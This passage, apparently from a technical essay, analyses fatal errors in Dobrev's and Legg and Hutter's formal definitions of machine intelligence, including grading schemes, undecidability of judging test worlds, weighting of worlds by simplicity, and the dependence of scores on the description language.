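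Not every error is fatal, either, as we saw with the world that gives a single reward of 1 when the agent first finds the right answer, however long that takes. Legg and Hutter's condition limits how much reward a world gives but not when, so the same idea works with a series of rewards. Suppose the agent has 1,000 actions and only one is right. The right action earns ½ the first time the agent takes it, ¼ the second time, ⅛ the third time and so on. A wrong action earns nothing but doesn't use up a reward.

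After j rewards, the agent has earned 1 − 2⁻ʲ and can still earn the remaining 2⁻ʲ. Its best attainable total is therefore always 1, however many wrong actions it has taken. No error in this world is fatal, and the agent can learn from the first reward which action is right. Dobrev mistakenly considers whether the total so far can fall, but his own definition of a fatal error depends on the best result the agent can still achieve.

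He compared the bounded total to a professor who seemed to have a limited number of A grades, so students wanted to be examined early. But those students were competing with each other, while an agent in Legg and Hutter's worlds has the whole total to itself. A world can also keep the reward available for as long as the agent needs.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) uses a later version of the measure in which rewards can be negative, so the total can fall as well as rise. An agent can lose 0.3 and gain it back. The expected total must exist and lie between −1 and 1. Some worlds no longer have a usable score, such as one that gives rewards of −1 and 1 in turn forever, because the total never settles.

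The bound has other problems. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* notes that in practice we can't tell whether a program that generates a world will keep rewards within it. Requiring the whole universe to limit its rewards also seems strange. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe has no rewards of its own, and that a separate system could observe the universe and give the agent rewards within the limit.

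The main problem for our purposes, though, is that the world with 1,000 actions is too easy in the same way as an endless average. An agent that finds the right action after a billion years still gets a total of 1. To penalise the delay, we would have to make later rewards smaller, and then the agent could never recover what it lost by being late.

This is true of any score that is a single number. Suppose an agent wastes some time and then acts as well as possible. If it scores the same as it would have without the delay, the score doesn't penalise the delay. If it scores lower, the delay has permanently lowered the best attainable score, so it was a fatal error by Dobrev's second definition. We therefore can't penalise every delay and also keep every error repairable.

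### Dobrev's grade

Dobrev's answer in the paper published in 2025 is to use more than one number. The *grade* of an endless life is the sequence

Success, reward₁, reward₂, reward₃, …,

where Success is the long-run average and each reward is 1, 0 or −1. To compare two lives, we look for the first place where their grades differ, and the life with the higher number there is better. The timing of the rewards matters only if the long-run averages are equal, so a delay can lower the grade without being a fatal error.

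The chess program that kept postponing checkmate shows why he needed the extra numbers. It made no fatal errors, because it could always still win, but nothing made it win sooner rather than later. Under the grade, winning now gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0, so the program would checkmate immediately.

Dobrev preferred this to discounting, partly because he thought even a γ close to 1 would make an AI too greedy. Yet he described the grade's tie-breaking as maximum greed, like using an infinitely small γ, because the next reward counts for more than all later ones combined. If two lives have the same long-run average, one that starts with a reward of 1 followed by a million rewards of −1 ranks above one that starts with a reward of 0 followed by a million rewards of 1.

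Legg and Hutter give an example of how this affects learning. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. One agent always chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 steps, 1 for the next 4,900, and then at random forever. Both have a long-run average of ½. After 5,000 steps, the random agent has earned about 2,500 and the other has earned 4,900, a lead of about 2,400 that it keeps on average from then on. But if we apply the grade to expected rewards, the random agent wins because its expected first reward is ½ and the other agent's is 0.

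The grade can also cause the same kind of endless delay that it was meant to prevent. Suppose an agent is in a lost game that it can prolong for as long as it likes. Each extra move gives a reward of 0. If it resigns, it gets −1 once and then 1 at every later step. Compare resigning now with waiting one step:

| | Success | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resign now | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
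| Wait one step, then resign | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Waiting gets the better grade, because 0 is higher than −1. At the next step the agent faces the same choice and waits again. If it always takes the action that leads to the highest grade, it will wait forever, and like the chess program it will make no fatal errors and never succeed. Its long-run average will be 0, although it could have been 1.

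Dobrev criticises discounting for this tendency to put off bad rewards. When two paths lead to the same state, he suggests instead preferring the one with the higher total reward, or the shorter one if the totals are equal. This rule would solve the problem here, because both paths total −1 and resigning now is quicker. But he doesn't include it in his definition of the grade.

The grade also doesn't exclude slow learners from Dobrev's definition of AI. The best policy by this measure is impossible to compute, so he defines AI as any computable policy whose expected grade is close enough to the best one. To measure closeness, he brings back a discount factor of 0.5. A difference in success has weight 1, a difference in the first reward has weight ½, in the second ¼, and so on.

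In worlds made of independent, deterministic games, a program could copy the best policy for its first ten steps and then try every sequence of moves, as TD2 does. It would eventually reach the same success as the best policy. Rewards after the tenth have a combined weight of only 2⁻¹⁰, and two rewards can differ by at most 2, so the program's distance from the best policy would be less than 0.002, even if it took 2¹⁰⁰⁰ games to learn how to win. Dobrev doesn't say how small this distance must be, but to get it below 0.000002, the program would only have to copy the best policy for ten more steps.

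## Can anyone tell whether a given world is good?

Anyone who applies Dobrev's 2004 definition judges a program only in good worlds, so they have to know which worlds are good. An examiner outside the world may have a complete description of it, while the agent inside has only its own experience. The examiner's task is easiest when the world is small and the only question is whether it contains fatal errors.

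### A small world on paper

Suppose a deterministic world has five states, with two actions in each:

| State | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to 2, reward 0 | go to 4, reward 1 |
| 2 | go to 3, reward 1 | go to 1, reward 0.2 |
| 3 | go to 2, reward 0.6 | go to 5, reward 1 |
| 4 | stay, reward 0.5 | go to 5, reward 0.9 |
| 5 | stay, reward 0.4 | go to 4, reward 0.3 |

The best long-run plan is to get to some loop of states and stay on it, so we only have to compare five loops:

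| Loop | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 → 3 → 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 → 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 → 5 → 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 → 5 | 0.4 |

The agent can reach the loop that averages 0.8 from states 1, 2 and 3, but it can average at most 0.6 from states 4 and 5. So exactly two of the ten actions are fatal, going from 1 to 4 and from 3 to 5. Both give an immediate reward of 1, more than the harmless action in the same state, so an agent that considered only the next reward would choose the fatal action both times.

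Larger worlds have too many loops to list, but fast algorithms can find the best one without listing them all. Adding chance doesn't make the problem much harder. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) points out that finite MDPs can be solved efficiently when the agent sees the state. The examiner works out V and Q, as we did for the ferry and the raft, and any action whose Q is lower than V is fatal.

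"Efficiently" here is relative to the number of states, which can be enormous even if a world's description is short. The tic-tac-toe world has at most 3⁹ × 9 = 177,147 combinations of board and eye position, which a computer can handle easily. A world with 100 on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

### Checking the map without the rewards

An examiner might want to approve a world before anyone has chosen its rewards. *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* (Tsitsiklis, 2007) compares two conditions that depend only on the map. If an MDP meets either one, the best long-run average is the same from every state whatever the rewards are, so the MDP has no fatal errors.

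The *unichain* condition requires that, under every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is only one group of states in which the agent can end up circulating forever. Tsitsiklis proves that deciding whether a world violates this condition is NP-complete. No known algorithm does this in time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the world, and finding one would lead to similarly fast algorithms for a huge family of other hard problems.

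His proof turns a logic puzzle into a world. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses, each with three ways to satisfy it. The world has 2 + 4n + m states with three actions in each, and some policy splits the states into two separate groups exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a world with 802 states and more than 10³⁸² policies to check one by one.

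The examiner doesn't need the unichain condition. The town with two jobs violates it, because an agent that always keeps its current job could stay in either one forever, but the town contains no fatal errors. The other condition, which textbooks call weakly communicating and Tsitsiklis calls weak accessibility, is more general, and standard network algorithms can check it quickly.

He also shows that no condition on the map alone can do better. If a world isn't weakly communicating, the best average differs between states for a whole range of possible rewards. The five-state world isn't weakly communicating, because the agent can circulate forever between 2 and 3 but can't get back there from 4 or 5. If we raise the reward for going from 5 to 4 from 0.3 to 0.7, the loop between 4 and 5 also averages 0.8 and the world has no fatal errors, but a test based only on the map would still have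 to reject it.

### When the state is hidden

These methods work because the agent can see the state. Chatterjee and colleagues study the opposite extreme, in which the agent knows the rules of the world but sees neither the state nor the rewards. It can only keep track of how likely each state is. If b(s) is the current probability of state s, then after action a the probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a),

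where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads from s to s′. Even two hidden states allow infinitely many different probabilities, so the examiner no longer has a finite list of situations to work through.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy in a world with hidden states achieves more than a given average reward. Nor can any algorithm always approximate the best average. Even if that average is guaranteed to be either above 0.6 or below 0.5, no algorithm can always tell which.

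This result is about the best average, but adding one choice connects it to fatal errors. Before the agent enters the hidden world, we offer it a job that pays x forever. Taking the job means never entering the hidden world, so it is a fatal error exactly when the best average there is above x. An examiner who could always recognise fatal errors could therefore answer the question that Madani and colleagues proved unanswerable.

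Some worlds with hidden states are easier. Chatterjee and colleagues call a world *ergodic* if the effect of its past gradually fades whatever the agent does. This is another use of the word. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of jumping to a random state at every step, regardless of the action. If two agents start with different probabilities for the states and take the same actions, the difference between their probabilities shrinks by at least a tenth at each step. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of it remains. The effect of an early mistake fades in the same way, so an ergodic world contains no fatal errors.

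In principle, the examiner can always find out whether a world with n states is ergodic by checking action sequences of length up to (3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2. For five states this length is 90, and with two actions there are about 10²⁷ sequences that long. Chatterjee and colleagues show that an algorithm can then approximate the best average as closely as we like, but no algorithm can always decide whether it is above a given number. So the examiner can be sure that a world has no fatal errors without being able to say exactly how well an agent could do there.

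### Worlds described by programs

Dobrev describes his worlds by Turing machines. Their tape is endless, so a world can have infinitely many states even if nothing is hidden from the examiner. No algorithm can always tell whether such a world contains a fatal error. The following proof uses a standard method but isn't from the literature.

Take any program M that needs no input. We build a world with two actions:

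- Action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent at the start.
- Action b starts M. The world runs one step of M for every step of the agent's life, gives a reward of 0 and ignores what the agent does. If M halts, the agent returns to the start.

If M halts after a million steps, the agent misses about a million rewards by choosing b, but its best long-run average is still 1. If M never halts, the best average falls from 1 to 0. So b is a fatal error exactly when M never halts. If an algorithm could identify fatal errors in every world, we could use it to determine whether any given program halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

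This world isn't too complicated for a human, who can get a perfect score by always choosing a. So the world is good if M halts and bad if M doesn't, and no algorithm can decide which is true for every M.

If M does halt, the examiner can confirm it by running M for long enough. But suppose instead that b gives a reward of 1 at every step while M runs and 0 forever once M has halted. Now b is fatal exactly when M halts. If M never halts, the world is good, but the examiner could run M forever without learning this. So no method can eventually confirm every good world or eventually detect every bad one.

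Dobrev ran into a similar problem in 2005. Some Turing machines hang, meaning they compute forever without producing the next observation. He didn't want to exclude them, partly because nobody can check whether a machine will hang, so he interrupted any machine that computed for more than 800 steps and counted the game as a draw. This limit doesn't help with the worlds above, which never hang. They only have to run one step of M at a time, so the next observation always arrives promptly.

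Limiting M's memory would help in theory. A program with 100 bits of memory has a fixed number of possible configurations, and if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a configuration and will never halt. But that number is at least 2¹⁰⁰, so the check could take too long to be practical. Building worlds that can't contain fatal errors, like Dobrev's series of independent games, is much easier than inspecting worlds that somebody else has built.

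### The view from inside

The agent is in a worse position than the examiner. If it chooses a for a million steps, it sees a million rewards of 1 whether or not M halts. If it then chooses b and gets a million zeros, M might still halt at the next step.

An agent can't tell from any finite life whether its world is good. Suppose it has lived for a million steps in a good world where it can earn more than 0 on average. We can change the world so that, from the next step onwards, one of the agent's actions leads to a reward of 0 forever. The changed world is bad, but the agent's experience so far is exactly the same. And if an agent has received only zeros, we can imagine a world where it escapes at the next step and is never trapped again.

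Prior knowledge narrows the possibilities but doesn't make them safe to investigate. Suppose an agent in state 1 of the five-state world knows that it has five states with two actions in each. The agent still has to try the second action to find out where it leads, and trying it is a fatal error.

Dobrev made a similar point in 2013, when he said that no experiment can settle whether a program could compute our world. In a 2018 paper, he added that every world of limited duration is computable. A program could contain a table of what happens after each possible sequence of actions, so a finite life never rules out a computable world.

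Dobrev's program of 2022 looks for the simplest models that fit its life so far, without proving anything about its world. This search is uncomputable, so Dobrev allows a model of complexity k only 1,000 · k steps of computation for each step of life. The program then looks a fixed number of steps ahead. If it looked 10,000 steps ahead in the world with M, even a perfect model would predict the same zeros after b whether M halts after 20,000 steps or never halts, so the program couldn't determine whether b is fatal.

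### Too complicated for which human?

The other half of Dobrev's definition, that a good world must not be too complicated for a human, is vague in a different way. In 2013 he asked, "Who is the man we compare with?" If we define a chess program as one that plays better than the world champion, the same program may qualify under one champion but not the next. Requiring it to beat every human has the same problem, because the best human also changes.

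In *AI in arbitrary world* (2005), Dobrev offers a tic-tac-toe world as a test for people as well as programs. He tells his readers he is sure they can manage it because they manage in the real world, which is much more complicated. But he adds that people spend about 20 years on education before they understand the real world.

When he gave his students a tic-tac-toe world, they couldn't manage it. He didn't consider the result reliable, because the students had only 45 minutes and no practice with such problems, and he thought unnecessary coding of the observations had made the world too complex for them. At one move every two seconds, a person can make 1,350 moves in 45 minutes. A program in his 2005 test can make up to 100,000, which would take a person more than 55 hours at that speed.

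The coding matters because people use what they already know. Suppose we replace the cross, the nought and the empty cell with three arbitrary letters. The world becomes much harder for a person, because nothing suggests that it is tic-tac-toe, but it stays exactly as hard for a program that starts with no knowledge. So whether the world is "too complicated for a human" depends partly on prior knowledge, which Dobrev wanted to keep out of his definition.

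By 2018 Dobrev had a longer list of difficulties. He notes that a person doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, and does better if they take the task seriously. We would also have to decide how long they get for each move. No one starts from nothing, since even a newborn has had some training in the womb. A trained person would take notes and analyse them, while an untrained one might notice a pattern only in a picture.

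The notes matter because, with unlimited paper, Dobrev's immortal "abstract human being" can carry out any program by hand, including slow learners like TD2. No world that a program could cope with would then be too complicated for this person. If we take away the paper or limit the time, the clause excludes some worlds, but which ones depends on the limits we choose.

### The unpredictable and the contrary

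Even a world too complicated for any program to compute can be free of fatal errors. In Dobrev's "Impossible World", the agent has to guess each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that no program can generate. A wrong guess doesn't affect later digits, so it can't be fatal.

Neither a program nor a human can predict the whole sequence, but Dobrev points out that both may find partial patterns, such as more 0s than 1s, or a 1 being more likely after a 0. Suppose every second digit is 0 and the others form an uncomputable sequence. An agent that notices this can guess 0 for every second digit and toss a coin for the others, and it will be right three times in four on average. Dobrev requires an AI to understand its world better than a human does, but not completely.

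For any particular program, a computable world can be much worse. Dobrev claimed in 2004 that every program has some world too complicated for it, but he gave no example. Ryabko and Hutter's sequence that always contradicts the agent's guess provides one. If the agent is a deterministic program P, the world can run a copy of P, see what it would guess and produce the opposite digit. This takes only a few more lines of code than P itself, so a simple program has a simple world that defeats it:

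| How the program guesses | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| The same as the last digit (0 at first) | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Whatever followed the last digit the previous time it appeared (0 if it hasn't) | 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 |

The third sequence soon settles into repeating 1 1 0 0. A person would quickly see the pattern in all three, but each program gets every digit wrong forever. (A program that tosses coins can avoid this, since it will be right half the time on average.)

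This is a serious problem for Dobrev's definition. The definition would fail if one good world defeated every program, which is why he examined the world that dislikes robots. It also fails if each deterministic program has its own good world that defeats it. Against its own contrary sequence, P scores 0, while a person who tosses a coin scores ½ on average. The sequence contains no fatal errors, so Dobrev can exclude it only on the grounds that it is too complicated for a human.

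He can't exclude it for the three programs in the table, and they should fail. For a very capable program, the sequence might look completely random to people, and then it would be reasonable to say the world is too complicated for them. But a person with a computer and a copy of P could run P, give the opposite answer each time and score 1. Whether P counts as AI would then depend on which tools we let the human use.

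### A limit on complexity

In 2005 Dobrev removed the human from the definition and limited the size of the Turing machine that generates the world, mainly by its number of internal states. He calls this limit the AI's "level of intelligence". He expects the AI to be more intelligent than a human at some level, but admits he can't say which.

The size limit is precise, and anyone can check it by counting. It also excludes most worlds built to contradict a large program, because such a world contains a copy of the program and is usually too large itself. Dobrev's cap of 800 steps of computation also prevents a world from copying a program that runs for longer than that before each move. Without the cap, no program much smaller than the size limit could cope in every admissible world, because the world that contradicts it would be small enough to be admitted. But Dobrev no longer requires success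 in every world, only a good average.

Dobrev's approach loses the connection with what people find difficult. A short program can print the digits of π, but most people who saw them as a string of unfamiliar symbols could only guess the next one. A complete description of a large town would be very long, yet people learn to live there without much trouble because they can learn one street at a time. Dobrev acknowledges that Turing machines are a poor model in this respect, because an agent usually understands either the whole machine or nothing. He suggests thinking of a world as a collection of largely independent parts.

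To count as AI, a program needs an average score of at least 0.7, a number Dobrev chose arbitrarily. In 2018 he said he would change it if it turned out to be much lower or higher than a human's score, but he had already concluded in 2013 that a human's score is hard to measure by experiment.

In 2022 he gave up the fixed limit as well. His definition now considers worlds of complexity k and lets k grow without end, so no world is too complicated to be included. Simpler worlds count for more because more Turing machines generate them.

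## Does averaging over many worlds make fatal errors harmless?

In 2004 Dobrev required a program to cope in every good world, so a single world with a fatal error could spoil the definition. By 2018 he required only a good average. His test that year puts a program through 1,000 worlds, with one life of up to 1,000 games in each, and takes the average result as its IQ.

Dobrev now wrote that fatal errors "are not really a problem". He was discussing a test by Hernández-Orallo and others in which a program moves around a labyrinth, chasing something good and avoiding something bad. He guessed that they had kept to one kind of game to avoid fatal errors, and he thought this unnecessary because a few ruined lives out of many hardly change the average. He compared this to evolution, where some of a person's descendants will die from fatal mistakes but others will survive.

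In his 2025 paper, Dobrev partly returned to his old condition. He says his AI will cope well enough in any world without fatal errors. He no longer excludes worlds that have them, and says that although the AI may do badly there, its average over all possible worlds will still be good enough.

### A thousand lives

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 worlds start with a choice between heaven and hell, and the agent has to guess. Each guess gives a score of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent will guess right about 50 times, with a standard deviation of √(100 · ½ · ½) = 5. Each life's score has a weight of 1/1,000 in the average, so luck typically moves the average by about 0.005.

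If the agent scores 0.8 in the other 900 worlds, its expected average is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77, and its actual average will usually be between 0.76 and 0.78. In a single life that began with such a guess, it would score either 0 or 1. Dobrev is right that this kind of luck is unimportant over a large number of lives.

If the heaven and hell worlds have the same weight, averaging also means that a program no longer has to guess exactly as a human would. Any agent's expected scores in the two worlds add up to 1, so the pair adds the same amount to every agent's average.

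But the calculation assumes that the guesses succeed or fail independently. Suppose a program always starts with the left-hand button. The program's average is 0.82 if that button is right in all 100 worlds and 0.72 if it is wrong in all of them. Adding more worlds of the same kind wouldn't reduce this difference.

The comparison with evolution has the same weakness. Dobrev says in his later paper that people would risk extinction if they were all the same, because they would all act the same way in a given situation. His test runs the same program in all 1,000 lives, so only differences between the worlds can keep it from repeating the same fatal mistake.

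### An explorer and a cautious agent

Some agents take more risks than others, and this difference doesn't average out. Suppose an explorer tries everything. It scores 0.8 in safe worlds but 0 in worlds with a fatal error. A cautious agent scores 0.5 everywhere. If a share f of the worlds contain a fatal error, the explorer averages 0.8 · (1 − f):

| Share of worlds with a fatal error | Explorer | Cautious agent |
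|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The explorer is ahead only while fewer than 37.5% of the worlds are fatal. Using a million worlds instead of a thousand would only make the result more precise. Whoever chooses the worlds therefore also decides which agent counts as more intelligent. Dobrev's original rule sets f to zero, which favours the explorer as much as possible. His pass mark of 0.7 is stricter, since the explorer reaches it only if at most 12.5% of the worlds are fatal.

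The result also depends on when the disaster happens. In the 2018 test, an agent can enter a "blind alley", where no action is possible and its life ends early. Dobrev counts all the remaining games as losses. If the explorer averages 0.8 for 500 games before entering a blind alley, it still scores 0.4 in that life. Its overall average is then 0.8 − 0.4f, so it beats the cautious agent as long as fewer than 75% of the worlds are fatal.

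He considered scoring only the games played before death, but this would reward suicide. Suppose an agent has won 60 of its first 100 games and expects to lose the remaining 900. It would score 0.6 if it died now and 0.06 if it played on. Counting the unplayed games as losses removes this incentive, because the agent then scores 0.06 either way.

An agent can't learn about blind alleys by trial and error, because it can enter only one. But Dobrev thinks a very intelligent agent might see one coming, for example because it has fewer and fewer possible moves. People can also recognise some deadly situations without having died in one. Suppose a third agent explores as freely as the first but foresees three quarters of the fatal errors, and scores 0.8 in the worlds where it does. It averages 0.8 − 0.2f, so it beats both the others if any world is fatal. This is a good reason to keep fatal errors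 in the test, since a test without them can't reward such foresight.

Dobrev's test removes many of them, however. Before accepting a world, he has an agent that moves at random live one life there, and he discards the world if the agent enters a blind alley. If the agent had a 1% chance of entering one in each game, its chance of surviving 1,000 games would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Worlds with blind alleys that are easy to enter will therefore almost never appear in the test. A world with a trap where the games continue but the agent always loses can still be accepted, because the random agent needs only one victory and one loss.

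### Can we avoid choosing the weights?

Suppose we try to be neutral by giving every possible world the same weight. Consider a life of two steps, with two actions available at each step and a reward of 0 or 1 after each action. A deterministic world assigns a reward to each of the two possible first actions and each of the four possible two-action sequences, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such worlds. Whatever the agent does, each of its two actions is rewarded in 32 of them. Every agent therefore averages exactly ½ per step.

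Fatal errors are harmless in this average, but only because the agent's actions don't affect it. An action that was rewarded at the first step is no more likely to be rewarded at the second, so the agent has nothing to learn. Dobrev rejected equal weights in 2013 for this reason.

We could instead use no weights, and call one agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no agent is better than any other in this sense if we admit all computable worlds. If one agent does better than another in some world, the two must act differently at some point. In another world, the first agent's action at that point leads to hell and the second's leads to heaven. So if fatal errors are possible, we can't rank agents without deciding how much each world counts.

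### Weighting worlds by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simpler worlds more weight. The score of an agent with policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable world μ in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that world. K(μ) is the world's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A world with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The worlds can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

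*Universal Intelligence* justifies these weights with Occam's razor. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and 58 for k = 5. We prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to do well on average.

A world's weight depends on how complex it is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An extremely complex world could give the highest reward for every action. It would have very little weight, even though an agent that did nothing would do perfectly there.

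The measure includes worlds with fatal errors. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". You get the note only if you say yes. After a few rounds you would always say yes, but if you say it in the 13th round, he shoots you. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, because it is the most likely to succeed given what you know.

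Suppose each note is worth 0.05, so that all twenty are worth 1, and describing the gun takes 10 extra bits. The world with the gun then has 1/1,024 of the weight of the world without it. Saying yes in the 13th round gains 0.05 in the ordinary world. In the world with the gun, it loses the seven later notes, worth 0.35. After weighting, the gain is about 150 times the loss. A world where the man shoots you for saying no should also take about as long to describe, so the two threats roughly cancel.

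But these weights also make the score depend on luck again. Dobrev claimed in 2013 that, with enough worlds, "luck ceases to have an effect" on Legg and Hutter's score. This is true of 1,000 worlds with equal weights, but it can fail even with infinitely many worlds if a few have most of the weight. Suppose the worlds have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and each starts with a choice between heaven and hell. An agent that guesses wrong in the first world can't score more than ½, even if it guesses right in all the others. If the right answers are random, the score of an agent with fixed habits is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.29.

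### Is the score infinite?

Dobrev also claimed that Legg and Hutter's score is infinite for every program, because they overlooked how quickly the number of possible programs grows with length. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if each were a valid program with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1. The sum over all lengths would be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. He thought this was easy to fix by averaging the results at each level of complexity before adding them up.

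But Legg and Hutter had already avoided the problem. They measure complexity on a *prefix* machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. For example, if 0, 10, 110 and 111 are valid programs, nothing else can be, because any other string starts with one of them or is the beginning of one. These four programs have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which add up to 1.

The total can never be more than 1. Suppose we toss a coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits. The chance that the sequence starts with a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. It can't start with two different valid programs, because one would have to be the beginning of the other, so the chances add up to at most 1. The measure counts each world only once, by its shortest program, and no agent can expect a total reward above 1 in any world. So the score is at most 1, and Dobrev's objection is wrong.

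Leike and Hutter add that no agent can score 0 or 1, because the measure includes a world that gives the highest reward whatever the agent does and another that never gives any.

### Which language describes the worlds?

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. For Kolmogorov complexity, the language is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Translating a program into another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. This matters little in pure prediction, where Leike and Hutter note that changing the language changes a universal predictor's number of errors only by a constant. That bound doesn't protect an agent that can make a fatal error, because a single error can determine its whole score.

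In the game with the gun, for example, if describing the gun took only two extra bits instead of ten, saying yes in the 13th round would still gain 0.05 in the ordinary world, but the weighted loss would be 0.35/4, or about 0.09. Saying no would then be the more intelligent answer, unless the language had an equally short description of the opposite threat.

Leike and Hutter take this much further by choosing a language in which one heaven-or-hell world has 99.9% of the weight. Any agent then scores more than 0.999 if its first action is right and less than 0.001 if it is wrong, whatever it does in the other worlds.

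Even AIXI can score close to 0, although it gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same language as AIXI does. We can find AIXI's first action and then choose a language that gives nearly all the weight to a world where this action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. An agent that takes almost any other first action then scores close to 1. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a language in which its score is as close as we like to the highest possible.

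The proof of this last result uses a "dogmatic" set of weights. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter construct a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows π, but sends it to hell as soon as it does anything else. Suppose the agent gives this world a probability of about 99% and spreads the remaining 1% over all computable worlds. Disobeying π can then be worth at most 0.01, because the agent would almost certainly go to hell. If obeying π is worth more than that, the agent obeys. It never learns whether disobeying really leads to hell, because it could only find out by disobeying.

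The policy π doesn't have to be good. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. An agent with these weights will keep earning ⅓ per step to avoid a fatal error that may not exist, although it could earn ½ on average by tossing a coin.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal was to weight each machine by how easily the others could simulate it, but no stable set of weights exists. We could instead require short translators to and from some standard language, but then we would have to choose the standard. A short translator in one direction isn't enough, since the rigged language in the example can run programs from the original language with only seven extra bits.

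Excluding fatal errors would help here. Leike and Hutter note an exception for what they call ergodic MDPs, in which no error is fatal. If the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, the value of its future approaches the best possible, even if it started with badly chosen weights. A threat of hell can't control an agent forever if none of the worlds it considers has a hell. Dobrev's 2004 restriction therefore has an advantage he didn't mention, since an agent in worlds with fatal errors may never recover from a bad initial assumption.

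Yet Dobrev says in his latest paper that his definition of AI doesn't depend on the language that describes the worlds. He admits that he can't prove this and suspects that nobody can. He notes that Hutter wrote that his own definition depends only "slightly" on the choice of machine.

If we can use any language we like, Dobrev's statement is false. To see why, suppose we add a label from 1 to 100 to every description in his own language. A description labelled 100 means what it did before. Any other label means that the agent gets 1 forever if its first action is a, and −1 forever otherwise. The new language can still describe every world the old one could, but 99% of its descriptions of each size now reward a. On Dobrev's scale from −1 to 1, an agent that starts with a averages at least 0.98, and one that starts with anything else averages at most −0.98. If we replace a with b in the new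 rule, b becomes the good first action and a becomes a bad one. No agent can be close to the best in both languages, so his statement can be true only if we exclude languages like these.

Even with an agreed language, someone could reject the preference for simple worlds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but not their use of Occam's razor to weight those environments. People's preference for simple explanations in intelligence tests doesn't show how common fatal errors are in the environments where an agent will have to act.

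### A policy that "never makes fatal errors"

In his 2025 paper, Dobrev says that his best policy "never makes fatal errors", but also that an agent may do badly in a particular world if a fatal error is possible there. Both claims can be true because an agent following the best policy doesn't know which world it is in.

At each step, the policy considers every Turing machine with k states that would have produced the agent's life so far. All of these machines have equal weight. For each possible action, the policy works out the highest average success it could still achieve over all of them. It then lets k grow without limit, takes the limit of the results and chooses the action with the highest value. (Early rewards break ties.)

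Suppose the agent has a safe job that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and there is a button it has never pressed. In 70% of the worlds that fit its life so far, counted by weight, pressing the button raises its reward to 0.8 per step forever. In the other 30%, its reward falls to 0 forever. Pressing the button gives an average reward of 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56 per step, so the best policy is to press it.

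If the agent is actually in one of the dangerous worlds, its best attainable success falls from 0.5 to 0, which is a fatal error by Dobrev's second definition. But no other choice was better on average over all the worlds the agent might have been in. When we separate errors from bad luck, as we did with the ferry and the raft, the error is 0.56 − 0.56 = 0 and the bad luck is 0.56.

So the best policy never makes a fatal error if we judge it by the average over all the worlds that still fit its experience, but it can make one in the world it is actually in. The two standards would agree if only one world fitted, but the policy considers worlds of unlimited complexity, so infinitely many always fit.

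If 40% of the worlds were dangerous instead of 30%, pressing the button would be worth only 0.48, and the best policy would keep its job. The best choice changes at 37.5%, as it did for the explorer and the cautious agent. Each of those two agents makes the best choice for some set of weights. When 30% of the worlds are dangerous, the best policy ruins 30% of its lives, by weight, and still has the highest average.

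## How have sets of test worlds been built, and what have they measured?

An agent's average score depends on the worlds it is tested in, so anyone calculating one has to choose a set of worlds. Random programs are a convenient source, but many are unsuitable. Some compute forever without producing the next observation. Others run out of possible moves, give the same rewards whatever the agent does, or trap it after a single mistake.

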